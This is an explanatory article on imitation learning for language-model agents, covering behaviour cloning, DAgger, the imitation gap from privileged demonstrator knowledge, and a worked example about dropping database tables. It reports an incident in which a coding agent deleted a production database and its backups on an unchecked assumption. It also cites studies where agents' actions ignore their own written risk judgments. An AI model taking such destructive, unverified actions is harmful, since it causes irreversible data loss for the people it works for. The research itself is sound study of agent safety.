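# Copied reasoning traces and the student's own states: off-policy imitation compared with learning from one's own actions

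## What is copied when an agent imitates a risk analysis

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. After reading a request, it writes some reasoning, issues a command, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Some commands cause irreversible damage, so developers want agents to consider risk before acting. They often teach this by imitation. A stronger model or a person works through example tasks and, before each action, writes down what could go wrong and whether it could be reversed. The developers then train another model to reproduce this record, including the reasoning. The record depends on the situations its writer was in and what the writer knew, but a model can learn the wording even if it never encounters those situations or lacks that knowledge.

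The *student* is the model in training, and the *demonstrator* (many papers write "teacher" or "expert") is the person or model whose records it is trained to copy. The *trace* is the reasoning written before an answer or an action. The *risk analysis* is the part of the trace about what could go wrong with the next action and whether anyone could undo it.

Two recent systems show what these risk analyses look like. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first plans, then may write a safety check, then acts or refuses. The check covers harmful intent, sensitive data, permission changes and irreversible effects. The agent learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. *InvThink* (2025) starts with imitation. For each training query, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of possible harms (2.4 on average), an analysis of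 their consequences and a plan to mitigate them. The student learns to reproduce that text and the safe answer after it, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. InvThink deals with single questions and answers, whereas an agent writes this kind of text before a command that changes something.

### States, actions and the imitation loss

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give a notation that fits this setting. A task begins with a prompt $x$. At turn $t$ the agent produces an action $a_t$, which includes both the trace and the tool call, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a database command. The *state* is everything the agent has in its context when it acts:

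$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one run from prompt to finish. The state here includes earlier reasoning traces, though some chat formats remove them. For example, the default format of Qwen3, an open-weight model family used in many of these experiments, deletes the reasoning from past turns and keeps only the replies.

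*Behaviour cloning* is supervised training on the demonstrator's trajectories. Write $\pi_e$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of recorded pairs $(s, a)$, each a state that the demonstrator reached and the action it took there. An action is a string of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

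In words, the student does well when it gives high probability to the next token the demonstrator wrote, in a state the demonstrator reached, after the tokens the demonstrator had already written. If the action consists of a trace $z$ followed by a tool call $u$, the inner sum splits in two:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s, z)$$

The first term rewards the student for matching the wording of the risk analysis. The second rewards the right command given the demonstrator's wording, but the student will later have to choose commands based on analyses it wrote itself. Neither term depends on whether the risk analysis is true. If the student's context lacks the fact that determined which of two sentences the demonstrator wrote, the student minimizes its loss by writing each sentence about as often as the demonstrator did in similar-looking states.

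Agent training in practice follows this recipe closely. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) explains that the research agent MiroThinker is trained with tool outputs collected beforehand and pasted into its context, so no tool runs during this stage, even if the student would have preferred another command. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the method, since the agent never observes the results of actions the expert did not take.

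Developers filter the demonstrations, usually by their results. For their behaviour-cloning baseline, Li and colleagues had a stronger model attempt 2,338 software-repair tasks and kept the 684 trajectories whose final code passed the tests. Such a filter removes runs that ended badly but keeps runs that ended well for reasons the student could not have known.

The loss normally covers the reasoning and the tool calls but not the tool outputs, as in *When Should Agents Think?* (2026). A developer can also exclude the reasoning, so that the student isn't trained to copy it. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) sets up that comparison on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. "Full" supervision trains on the complete output, while "masked" supervision excludes the thinking tokens, which removes the first of the two terms above and keeps the second.

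A low loss on the training tasks is weak evidence of safety on new ones. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained students to imitate a safe demonstrator and an unsafe one in three settings, including a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent doing customer-relations work. The two demonstrators were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on unseen tasks. They attribute this to safe behaviour varying with the task in a more complicated way than plain execution does. This problem is different from missing knowledge, although a student could have both.

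### Whose states and whose labels

Training data is *on-policy* when the developers sampled it from the current student, and *off-policy* when something else produced it. Behaviour cloning uses only off-policy data. Li and colleagues compare it with its main alternatives by where the states come from, where the actions to be learned (the labels) come from, and how much each sample counts.

| Method | Whose states | Whose labels | Weight on each sample |
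|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The demonstrator's | The demonstrator's | 1 for every sample |
| DAgger | A mixture of the demonstrator's and the student's | The demonstrator's | 1 for every sample |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's own output | $\log \pi_e(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The student's | The student's own output | The advantage $A(s,a)$ |

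Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in a 2011 paper. The student takes some of the turns, so the run reaches states that result from the student's own actions, and at every state the demonstrator supplies the action it would have taken there. The student's share of the turns grows over training, but in the runs of Li and colleagues it stopped growing early. The chance that the demonstrator took a given turn started at 100% and fell by 20 points per round to a floor of 60%, so the demonstrator still took most of the turns in the last rounds.

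In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole output and a stronger model scores each token. A token's training weight is positive if the stronger model assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. This requires the stronger model's token probabilities, which a human demonstrator cannot provide and many commercial models do not expose.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. It lets the student finish a run, checks the result, and raises the probability of actions from runs that did better than expected. The advantage measures how much better a run did than expected. It typically comes from one verdict at the end of a long run, and when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, the student learns nothing from comparing them.

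As the last column shows, behaviour cloning and DAgger give every sentence of a risk analysis the same weight, whether it rests on the demonstrator's private knowledge or anyone could have written it from the context.

### Dropping old database tables

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server by dropping database tables that nobody uses any more. The agent can list the tables with their sizes and last access dates, check whether a table has a backup, take a snapshot, and drop a table.

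The demonstrator's context also includes an inventory of all existing backups. For one table it writes "this table has a backup, so dropping it is recoverable" and drops it. For another it writes "no backup, so take a snapshot first" and does so before dropping the table. Both statements are true, and both actions are sensible.

The student gets the same request and list of tables, but not the inventory. It could run the backup check to learn what the demonstrator read off the inventory for each table. The demonstrator had no reason to run that check, so the trajectories contain no example of it. Behaviour cloning therefore teaches the student two sentences about backups but gives it no practice in finding out which one applies.

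Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, with a single call to the cloud provider. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not verified this. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action, and nothing in the report connects the accident to imitated traces. The accident does show that an unchecked assumption about recoverability can lead to serious data loss, and that having a backup does not guarantee the data can be recovered.

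### Three ways the copied sentence can fail

*The run has reached a state that no demonstration shows.* If the student starts a snapshot and the server, which is short of space, runs out of disk halfway through, the context then contains an error message and a partial snapshot file. The demonstrator was never in this position, so no trajectory contains the right next sentence. The student may well produce a familiar one, such as "a snapshot exists, so dropping the table is recoverable." A student that held the inventory could fail in the same way. In language models, the mismatch between training on the demonstrator's text and generating from the model's own text is called *exposure bias*. In imitation learning, the change in states is called *covariate shift*.

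*The state looks the same, but the inventory is missing.* Here the student has made no mistake yet. On the first turn, given the same request and list of tables as in training, it writes that the table has a backup. The demonstrator wrote the same words after reading this in the inventory, but the student has no inventory and is guessing.

The student may write a risk analysis that its action does not depend on. For example, it may write "no backup, so take a snapshot first" and then issue the drop command without taking one. It may also write a correct sentence and take the correct action, but would have taken that action whatever it had written. Someone reading the log can spot the first case, but to detect the second they have to change the sentence and see whether the action changes.

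In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on a task where the agent had to archive log files without moving any that were locked. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between them. When the file was locked, neither model ever moved it after the reasoning written for that version. After the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as when the file was unlocked. The action therefore followed the reasoning trace even when the trace contradicted the agent's own history.

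Editing only the sentences about the lock, however, changed the move in just one pair, so the action seems to follow a trace's plan and conclusion more than the fact stated in it. When the lock had changed since the agent last saw its value, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world, where edits to the reasoning text strongly redirected the agent's preferences among actions, while changes in whether its stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of mind.

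*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found cases in three open-weight models where the model judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred it to the alternatives. Pushing the models' internal activations toward a "block" verdict moved the preference for the action by only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equal-sized push aimed at the action itself. The push toward "block" also had almost no effect on the later action in a test that held the written verdict fixed. But when the written verdict was free to flip between "allow" and "block", the action shifted strongly in one of the models, Mistral. The finding is therefore about internal judgments and doesn't show that written warnings have no effect.

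When an agent's stated reasoning does not determine its action, the action can also be too cautious. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined the failures of agents that play poker by a stated rule. In about a third of these failures, the agent gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them. In one case, the rule and the numbers called for a raise, but the agent held back, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Similarly, the student in the database example might confirm that a backup exists and still take a needless snapshot.

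None of these experiments trained a student on someone else's risk analyses, so they show only that actions depend on the trace to different degrees across models and tasks. For that reason, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) measure the trace and the action separately in *AURA-Eval*. They cut trajectories off at a dangerous moment, let the model write the next thought and action, and score risk detection from the thought and safety from the action. They vary six features, including whether the action can be reversed. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found a consistent gap between what agents know about risks and what they do. Larger models and more reasoning did not simply close the gap, and the paper does not establish its cause.

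A statement in a trace is *grounded* when the student could derive it from its own state and knowledge, and when its action depends on it. The first condition fails with the missing inventory, and the second fails with the idle sentence. Either can fail in an unfamiliar state. Whether a sentence is grounded depends on the trace it appears in. "This table has a backup" is grounded when the demonstrator acts on it with the inventory open, but ungrounded when the student writes it from habit. It becomes grounded for the student too if the student first runs the backup check and acts on the result. A grounded statement can still be false, because a backup check can return stale information, and an ungrounded guess can be right. Zhang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling a rationale "ungrounded" when the model wrote it to justify an expert's action without seeing what the alternatives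 would have led to.

### Four views of the fault

Researchers locate the problem in different places, and their remedies differ accordingly.

- The fault lies in the states: the student trains on situations the demonstrator reached and then has to act in situations its own errors produce, where further errors can pile up.
- The fault lies in what the demonstrator knew: it wrote from *privileged information*, which the student will not have when it acts, and this leaves an *imitation gap* between the demonstrator's policy and the best copy open to the student.
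- Imitation is enough under stated conditions, chiefly *realizability*, the assumption that the policies the student can represent include the demonstrator's.
- The student must learn from the outcomes of its own actions, since a demonstration cannot tell it how its own judgments turn out.

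## First view: the student reaches states the demonstrator never showed

Roboticists developed this view while teaching cars to steer. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle, recorded camera images and his steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a video-game version of this task to explain why plain copying fails. A person drives around a track, a program fits a linear function from screen image to steering angle, and the learned policy soon drives off the road.

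Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it" after ruling out the usual explanations for the policy's failure. A linear function is good enough for the task. The policy predicts the driver's steering about as well on held-out images as on the training images, so it hasn't overfitted, and a much larger training set does not help. The remaining explanation is that the policy's own steering affects which images it receives next. Any learner makes occasional errors. After an error the car is nearer the edge of the road, where the images look unlike those in the training set, and this makes another error more likely. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong prediction does not affect the next example.

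Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested this in two games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, a behaviour-cloned policy kept falling off however many laps the human expert added, because the laps were all very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against one because no demonstration included that position. Similarly, if a demonstrator's database runs all go smoothly, none of its risk analyses will come from a run that has gone wrong.

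### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the argument into a theorem. A run has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. A mistake is a step at which the student picks a different action from the one the demonstrator would pick in that state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$ when the demonstrator has taken all the earlier steps, and let $\epsilon$ be its average over the run. A developer can estimate $\epsilon$ from held-out demonstrations. The theorem states that

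$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + T^2\epsilon$$

Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce the proof. Let $p_{t-1}$ be the probability that the student makes no mistake in the first $t-1$ steps. As long as it has made none, it has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is in a state the demonstrator could have reached. Write $d_t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ in this case, and $e_t$ for the student's chance of a mistake there. The demonstrator's own distribution of states is then a mixture:

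$$d^t_{\pi_e} = p_{t-1}\, d_t + (1-p_{t-1})\, d'_t$$

Here $d'_t$ covers the demonstrator's runs that pass through at least one earlier state where the student would have erred. Since $\epsilon_t$ averages the student's mistakes over both parts, $p_{t-1}e_t \le \epsilon_t$.

Now let the student run the task by itself. With $C_\pi(s)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$'s action in state $s$,

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, p_{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t} C_{\pi_\theta}(s) + (1-p_{t-1}) \cdot 1 \,\Big]$$

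In this line, the proof moves from the demonstrator's states to the student's. The first term covers states that both reach, where the measured error applies. The second covers the states after the student's first mistake. The demonstrations contain no information about the student's behaviour there, so Ross and Bagnell assume the highest possible cost, 1, for every remaining step.

The rest is addition. In the shared states the student's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $e_t$, which adds at most $\epsilon_t$ after weighting by $p_{t-1}$. The chance of an earlier mistake, $1-p_{t-1}$, is at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_{t-1}$. Therefore

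$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \le J(\pi_e) + T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\epsilon_i = J(\pi_e) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which a mistake can occur, and the other counts the steps it can spoil.

### Forty steps with a one per cent error rate

Take $T = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, with a demonstrator that never incurs a cost and a cost of 1 for each wrong step. If the student repairs every slip at once, $40 \times 0.01 = 0.4$ steps are wrong on average. If it never repairs one, step $t$ is wrong whenever a slip has occurred by then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. Summing over the run gives

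$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} (1 - 0.99^t) = 40 - 99\,(1 - 0.99^{40}) \approx 7.2$$

In both cases, about a third of the runs contain a slip. Without repair, a run with a slip has about 22 wrong steps.

| Average number of wrong steps at $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $T = 40$ | $T = 80$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every slip repaired at once | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No slip ever repaired | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Upper limit from the theorem, $T^2\epsilon$ | 16 | 64 |

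The limit of 16 is higher than 7.2 because the theorem allows the slips to bunch at the start. A student with a 40% chance of erring on the first step and no chance of a new slip later also has an average error of 0.01. If it never recovers from that first error, $0.4 \times 40 = 16$ steps are wrong on average. This case reaches the limit, so nobody can lower it without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper that also reaches it exactly. They also cite a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen described in 2006, for which their formula gives about 6.4 mistakes with these numbers.

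The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of wrong steps, and the actual number may be lower. At $T = 100$ the limit is 100 wrong steps out of 100, which rules nothing out. Bagnell adds that $T$ should stand for the time over which one mistake can keep causing others, which may be much shorter than the run. Later analyses, which belong to the third view, avoid the quadratic growth under added assumptions. The 2010 result does establish that a student can have a low error on the demonstrator's states and still have a very bad run.

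### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the student reaches. Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns the first step from the demonstrator. After it takes that step, the demonstrator shows what to do next, and a second policy learns from that. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states that it will later face, but a run of 40 steps needs 40 policies, trained one after another.

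DAgger gets by with one policy:

1. The demonstrator completes some runs, and the developers train a first student on them by behaviour cloning.
2. The current student attempts the task. The demonstrator may take a share $\beta_i$ of the steps in round $i$, so that a weak student still gets somewhere.
3. In every state the run visits, the demonstrator supplies the action it would take there. The developers record this label, but the run continues with whatever action the student or demonstrator took in step 2.
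4. The developers add the new pairs of state and label to all the earlier ones and train the next student on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds and keep the student that does best on validation runs.

In Super Tux Kart, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's player travelled 3,030 units on average when the demonstrator's share of the steps halved each round, and 2,980 when the student took every step from the second round on. The behaviour-cloned player stopped improving well below both distances. A player learned to get unstuck only when its training data included states in which it was stuck.

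The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round, the learner commits to a policy, whose loss is measured on the states it visits. The *regret* is the learner's average loss minus the average loss, on the same states, of the best single policy in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if its regret shrinks to zero or below as the rounds go on. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex.

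Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy over the states from all $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that, with unlimited runs per round, after about $T$ rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors) at least one of the students has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it visits. Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. Bagnell explains that either the demonstrator's labels on the collected states become too hard to predict, or one of the students imitates well over the whole run.

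Two of the theorem's conditions matter for language agents. The first is that losses are strongly convex, which is not true of large neural networks, though Bagnell reports that the method often works well without this condition. The second is that the demonstrator's average share of the steps goes to zero, and the comparison between the mixed runs and the student's own runs only becomes informative once $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$, or 2.5% for a run of 40 steps. Li and colleagues let the share decay towards zero in their general description of the method, but their students are large neural networks, so the theorem does not cover them and any benefit has to be shown by measurement.

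### Recoverability

A low error rate on the student's own states still leaves open how much each error costs. Let $u$ be the largest rise in the remaining cost that a single departure from the demonstrator's action can cause, if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that a student with error $\epsilon$ on its own states satisfies

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_e) + u\,T\epsilon$$

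The proof compares a run in which the student takes the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator takes the rest with one in which the student takes only the first $t-1$. The two runs differ only in who acts at step $t$. If the student agrees with the demonstrator there, the cost is the same. Otherwise it rises by at most $u$. Summing these differences from $t = 1$ to $T$ gives the difference between the student's cost and the demonstrator's.

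With the earlier numbers, $u = 1$ limits the extra cost to 0.4 and $u = 5$ limits it to 2. The recoverability condition holds if the demonstrator can recover within a few steps from any state the student reaches. Then $u$ stays small however long the run is, and the cost grows linearly in $T$. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$ and the limit is 16 again. Li and Zhang (2024) find that without recoverability a variant of DAgger only matches behaviour cloning.

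Risk analyses matter most where this condition fails. If the student deletes the only copy of a database table, no later action by the demonstrator restores it. Because $u$ is a maximum, a single such command that the student could issue makes it large. DAgger can still make the command less likely by adding labels in the states just before it, but its linear guarantee is weak when $u$ is large.

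AggreVaTe, a follow-up method from 2014, takes the cost of errors into account during training. As Attia and Dayan describe it, the student acts up to a random step and tries some action, the demonstrator finishes the run, and the learner records the total cost from that step on. A needless snapshot and a fatal drop then count differently, whereas DAgger counts each as one wrong label. This requires someone to run the task to its end and measure the cost.

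### The same problem in text generation

Researchers who trained networks to write text encountered the same mismatch. In the usual training method, *teacher forcing*, the network predicts each word from the correct previous words. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces the method to Williams and Zipser in 1989.

In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*. At each position the training program decides at random whether to feed the network the correct previous word or the network's own prediction. It starts with only correct words and uses more predictions as training proceeds. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch "exposure bias" and pointed out a defect in scheduled sampling. The target is always the next word of the reference text, whatever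 the network has written so far. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk", scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" a second time.

Scheduled sampling thus changes the states but keeps labels that belong to other states. DAgger would require the right next word after "I took a walk", which Ranzato and colleagues considered generally intractable to compute for text. Their own method, MIXER, starts with ordinary imitation and gradually moves to reinforcement learning, which scores the whole output. A language-model demonstrator makes DAgger practical again, because a developer can give it any half-finished run and ask for the next action. The action it gives may be wrong, but it is chosen for the state the student reached.

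### Why language agents are a hard case

How far an early error spreads depends on how much of its input the student produces. Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwritten words, where the learner sees an image of each letter and its own guess for the previous letter. DAgger improved accuracy modestly, from 83.6% with behaviour cloning to 85.5%, and they note that past predictions affect only a small part of the input. In the kart game, past steering affects the whole image, but the image looks normal again once the kart is back in the middle of the road.

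A language agent's context does not return to normal in this way, because it includes every earlier command and result, and usually every earlier risk analysis. Even after the student repairs a mistake, both the mistake and the repair remain in its context, so it never gets back to a history that the demonstrator could have produced. Whether this does harm depends on how much the student relies on the old text, which the bound does not measure. Two sound risk analyses rarely share their exact wording, so $\epsilon$ is only useful if it counts differences in substance, not wording, as mistakes.

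In the database example, suppose the student also has the backup inventory, so it knows everything the demonstrator knew. On its third turn it renames the table `sessions_tmp` to `sessions_old`, to mark it for removal. No demonstration contains a rename, and in every demonstration matching the name was enough to confirm that a table had a backup. The inventory lists a backup under the name `sessions_old`, but it is of a different table, which someone deleted last year. On turn 12 the student looks up the current name, finds the entry, writes "this table has a backup, so dropping it is recoverable" and drops the table.

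A few turns later, a reporting job fails because the table is missing. The student's context now contains its own statement that a backup exists. It treats the failure as minor and drops two related tables. A student without that statement in its context might have stopped.

With DAgger, the demonstrator would see the run up to the drop and write: "This table was called `sessions_tmp` until turn 3, and the inventory has no backup under that name, so take a snapshot first." The rename and the inventory are both in the student's context. After enough such examples, the student can learn to trace a table back to its earlier name.

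### Labels the student could not work out

If the student can't see the inventory, the same label is much less useful. The student can still learn to mention the table's earlier name, but it must again guess whether a backup exists. Further rounds of DAgger add more states, but in each one the demonstrator still writes down what it reads in the inventory.

The theorems still hold here, but their guarantees are weaker. The loss $\epsilon_N$ is that of the best policy available to the student, and missing information keeps it high. If 4 of the 40 steps depend on whether a backup exists, and the student can choose correctly on those steps at most half the time, then $\epsilon_N$ is at least 0.05. Even with $u = 1$, the limit on the extra cost is at least 2, five times the earlier 0.4. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that earlier work on efficient imitation learning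 has focused on students that can copy the expert perfectly, which differences in state information often make impossible.

In the Mario experiment, the demonstrator was a planning program that had access to the game's full internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the student only had features of the last few screen images. DAgger still helped a great deal, so it can help even when the demonstrator has more information than the student. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining distance to the end of the stage was due to the information the student lacked.

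He, Daumé and Eisner proposed a partial remedy in 2012, which Attia and Dayan call DAgger by coaching. A coach replaces the demonstrator's best action with one that is nearly as good and easier for the current student:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_a \; \lambda_i \,\mathrm{score}_{\pi_i}(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

The score measures how strongly the student already favours an action, $C$ is the action's cost, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much weight the coach gives to the student's preference. In the database case, a coach could choose "run the backup check" as the label, provided the student already gives that action a reasonable score. The student can run the check and read the answer itself.

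## Second view: the demonstrator writes from knowledge the student lacks

On this view, the problem starts before the student makes any mistake, because the demonstrator chose its words using information the student cannot see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a student learns in this case. Many of their tasks involve navigation. In these, the demonstrator is often a program that computes the shortest path from a complete map, while the student sees only its immediate surroundings.

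### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Let $w$ be the full situation, including facts that no agent has observed. The demonstrator sees one part of it, $f_e(w)$, and the student sees another, its state $s = f(w)$. Weihs and colleagues call $f$ a filtration function. If two situations give the same $f(w)$, the student must assign the same action probabilities in both. In the database example, the demonstrator's function keeps the fact that a table has a backup, and the student's function drops it.

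Let $\mu$ be the distribution of situations in the training data. Suppose the student can represent every policy that depends on $w$ only through $s$, and that training finds the lowest possible loss. The policy-averaging proposition states that the student then learns

$$\pi_{IL}(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mu}\big[\, \pi_e(a \mid w) \;\big|\; f(w) = s \,\big]$$

This is the average of what the demonstrator does in all situations that look like $s$ to the student, weighted by how often each occurs.

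The proof is short. Write $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ for the right-hand side. The student's probabilities are the same for all situations that share a state, so the demonstrator's probabilities can be averaged within each such group before computing the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[-\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid w)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid f(w))\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid f(w))\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid f(w))\Big]$$

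By Gibbs' inequality, the quantity $-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$ is smallest when $q = p$. The best student is therefore $\bar\pi$.

The proposition assumes a student of unlimited capacity, so a larger model or more demonstrations will not close the gap. They only bring the student closer to the average of the demonstrator's actions, which can be a bad policy even when each action is good.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. A player faces $N$ doors. The first opens with a fixed code that the player has to discover, and pays 1. Of the others, which need no code, one pays 2 and the rest pay −2, and the good door changes from game to game. A player who doesn't know where the good door is does best to learn the code and collect 1 every time. The demonstrator does know, so it opens the good door and collects 2. From the student's side, the demonstrator seems to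 pick among doors 2 to $N$ at random, and a student that does the same earns on average

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

With four doors this is −2/3. A demonstrator who didn't know where the good door was would have produced a better student, because the demonstrator would have entered the code and its clone (a student trained by behaviour cloning) would have earned 1.

In experiments with four doors and a ten-symbol code, the imitation methods, including DAgger, scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0. Each symbol is one of three, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and a learner is unlikely to find the right one by chance.

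In a second experiment, Weihs and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train students in a grid world where the agent has to find a goal in one of the corners. They varied how much farther the demonstrator could see than the student. Students came close to the best possible policy when the demonstrator saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when it saw even slightly farther. The largest differences in view did not always produce the worst students.

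### What the clone earns in the database example

Suppose half of the tables have backups. The reward for dropping a table is 1 if it has a backup and −10 if it does not. The reward for taking a snapshot and then dropping the table is 0.8 either way. Running the backup check reduces the reward by 0.05. Suppose also that the student acts on whatever it has just written.

The demonstrator reads the inventory, drops the backed-up tables and takes snapshots of the others, so it earns an average of $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$ per table. Its clone writes "this table has a backup" for half of the tables, regardless of which ones have backups. When it writes this, it drops the table and earns $(1 - 10)/2 = -4.5$ on average. Otherwise it takes a snapshot and earns 0.8. The clone therefore averages $(-4.5 + 0.8)/2 = -1.85$ per table.

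| Policy | Average return per table |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator with the inventory | 0.90 |
| Run the check, then act on the result | 0.85 |
| Take a snapshot every time | 0.80 |
| Clone of the demonstrator | −1.85 |

Missing information accounts for very little of the loss. A student without the inventory could earn 0.85 by checking, which is 0.05 less than the demonstrator earns. The student loses the other 2.70 by copying the demonstrator's words without having its reason for them.

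The training loss does not reflect this. Let $q$ be the share of tables for which the student claims a backup. Its loss on that choice, $-\tfrac12 \ln q - \tfrac12 \ln(1-q)$, is lowest at $q = 0.5$, but its return, $0.8 - 5.3q$, is highest at $q = 0$. A student that claimed a backup for only one table in ten would have a loss of 1.20, against 0.69 for the clone, but would earn 0.27 per table. Always choosing the more likely sentence can lower the return further. If 60% of the tables had backups, a clone that did this would claim a backup for every table and earn −3.4.

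Imitation also trains the student away from the best policy available to it. The demonstrator never runs the check, so the average in the proposition gives the check a probability of zero. A student that started out with a habit of checking would lose it in training.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem with the same structure. One of two doors hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. The agent can listen to find out where the tiger is, for a penalty of 1. The demonstrator already knows, so it never listens. Ignoring discounting, its imitator gets −45 on average, while an agent that listens first gets 9 if its hearing is perfect.

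No demonstration includes listening, so the penalty for listening can't be inferred from the demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the developer estimate it. Their method infers the other rewards from the demonstrations, then uses a simulator to compute a policy that weighs the penalty for gathering information against the risk of acting without it. In the database example, a developer would have to estimate the penalty for a check, and would also need some prior idea of the penalty for losing a table, because the demonstrations show that dropping a table without a backup is worse than taking a snapshot first, but not how much worse.

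### Relabelling with the inventory open

DAgger cannot remove the guess if the demonstrator keeps the inventory open. In any state where the student hasn't run the check, it has chosen its earlier actions without knowing about the backup, and nothing else in its context indicates whether the table has one. Half of the tables that lead to this state therefore have backups. The demonstrator labels these "has a backup" and the others "no backup", so the labels are still evenly split and still never include the check.

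Once a state contains a check result, the student's input includes the information the label depends on, so relabelling can teach the student to act correctly on the result. But the student has to run the check first, and the labels in earlier states train it to skip the check.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure in a maze. The demonstrator takes a shortcut through the maze because it can tell lava from safe path, but the two look identical to the student. Neither behaviour cloning nor DAgger produced a student that could follow the route.

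### Imitating only where imitation is possible

Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, which uses imitation in some states and reinforcement learning in others. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, from the student's own observations. If the auxiliary policy can reproduce the demonstrator's action in a state, the student presumably has the information it needs there. If it cannot, something is probably missing. The loss on each state is

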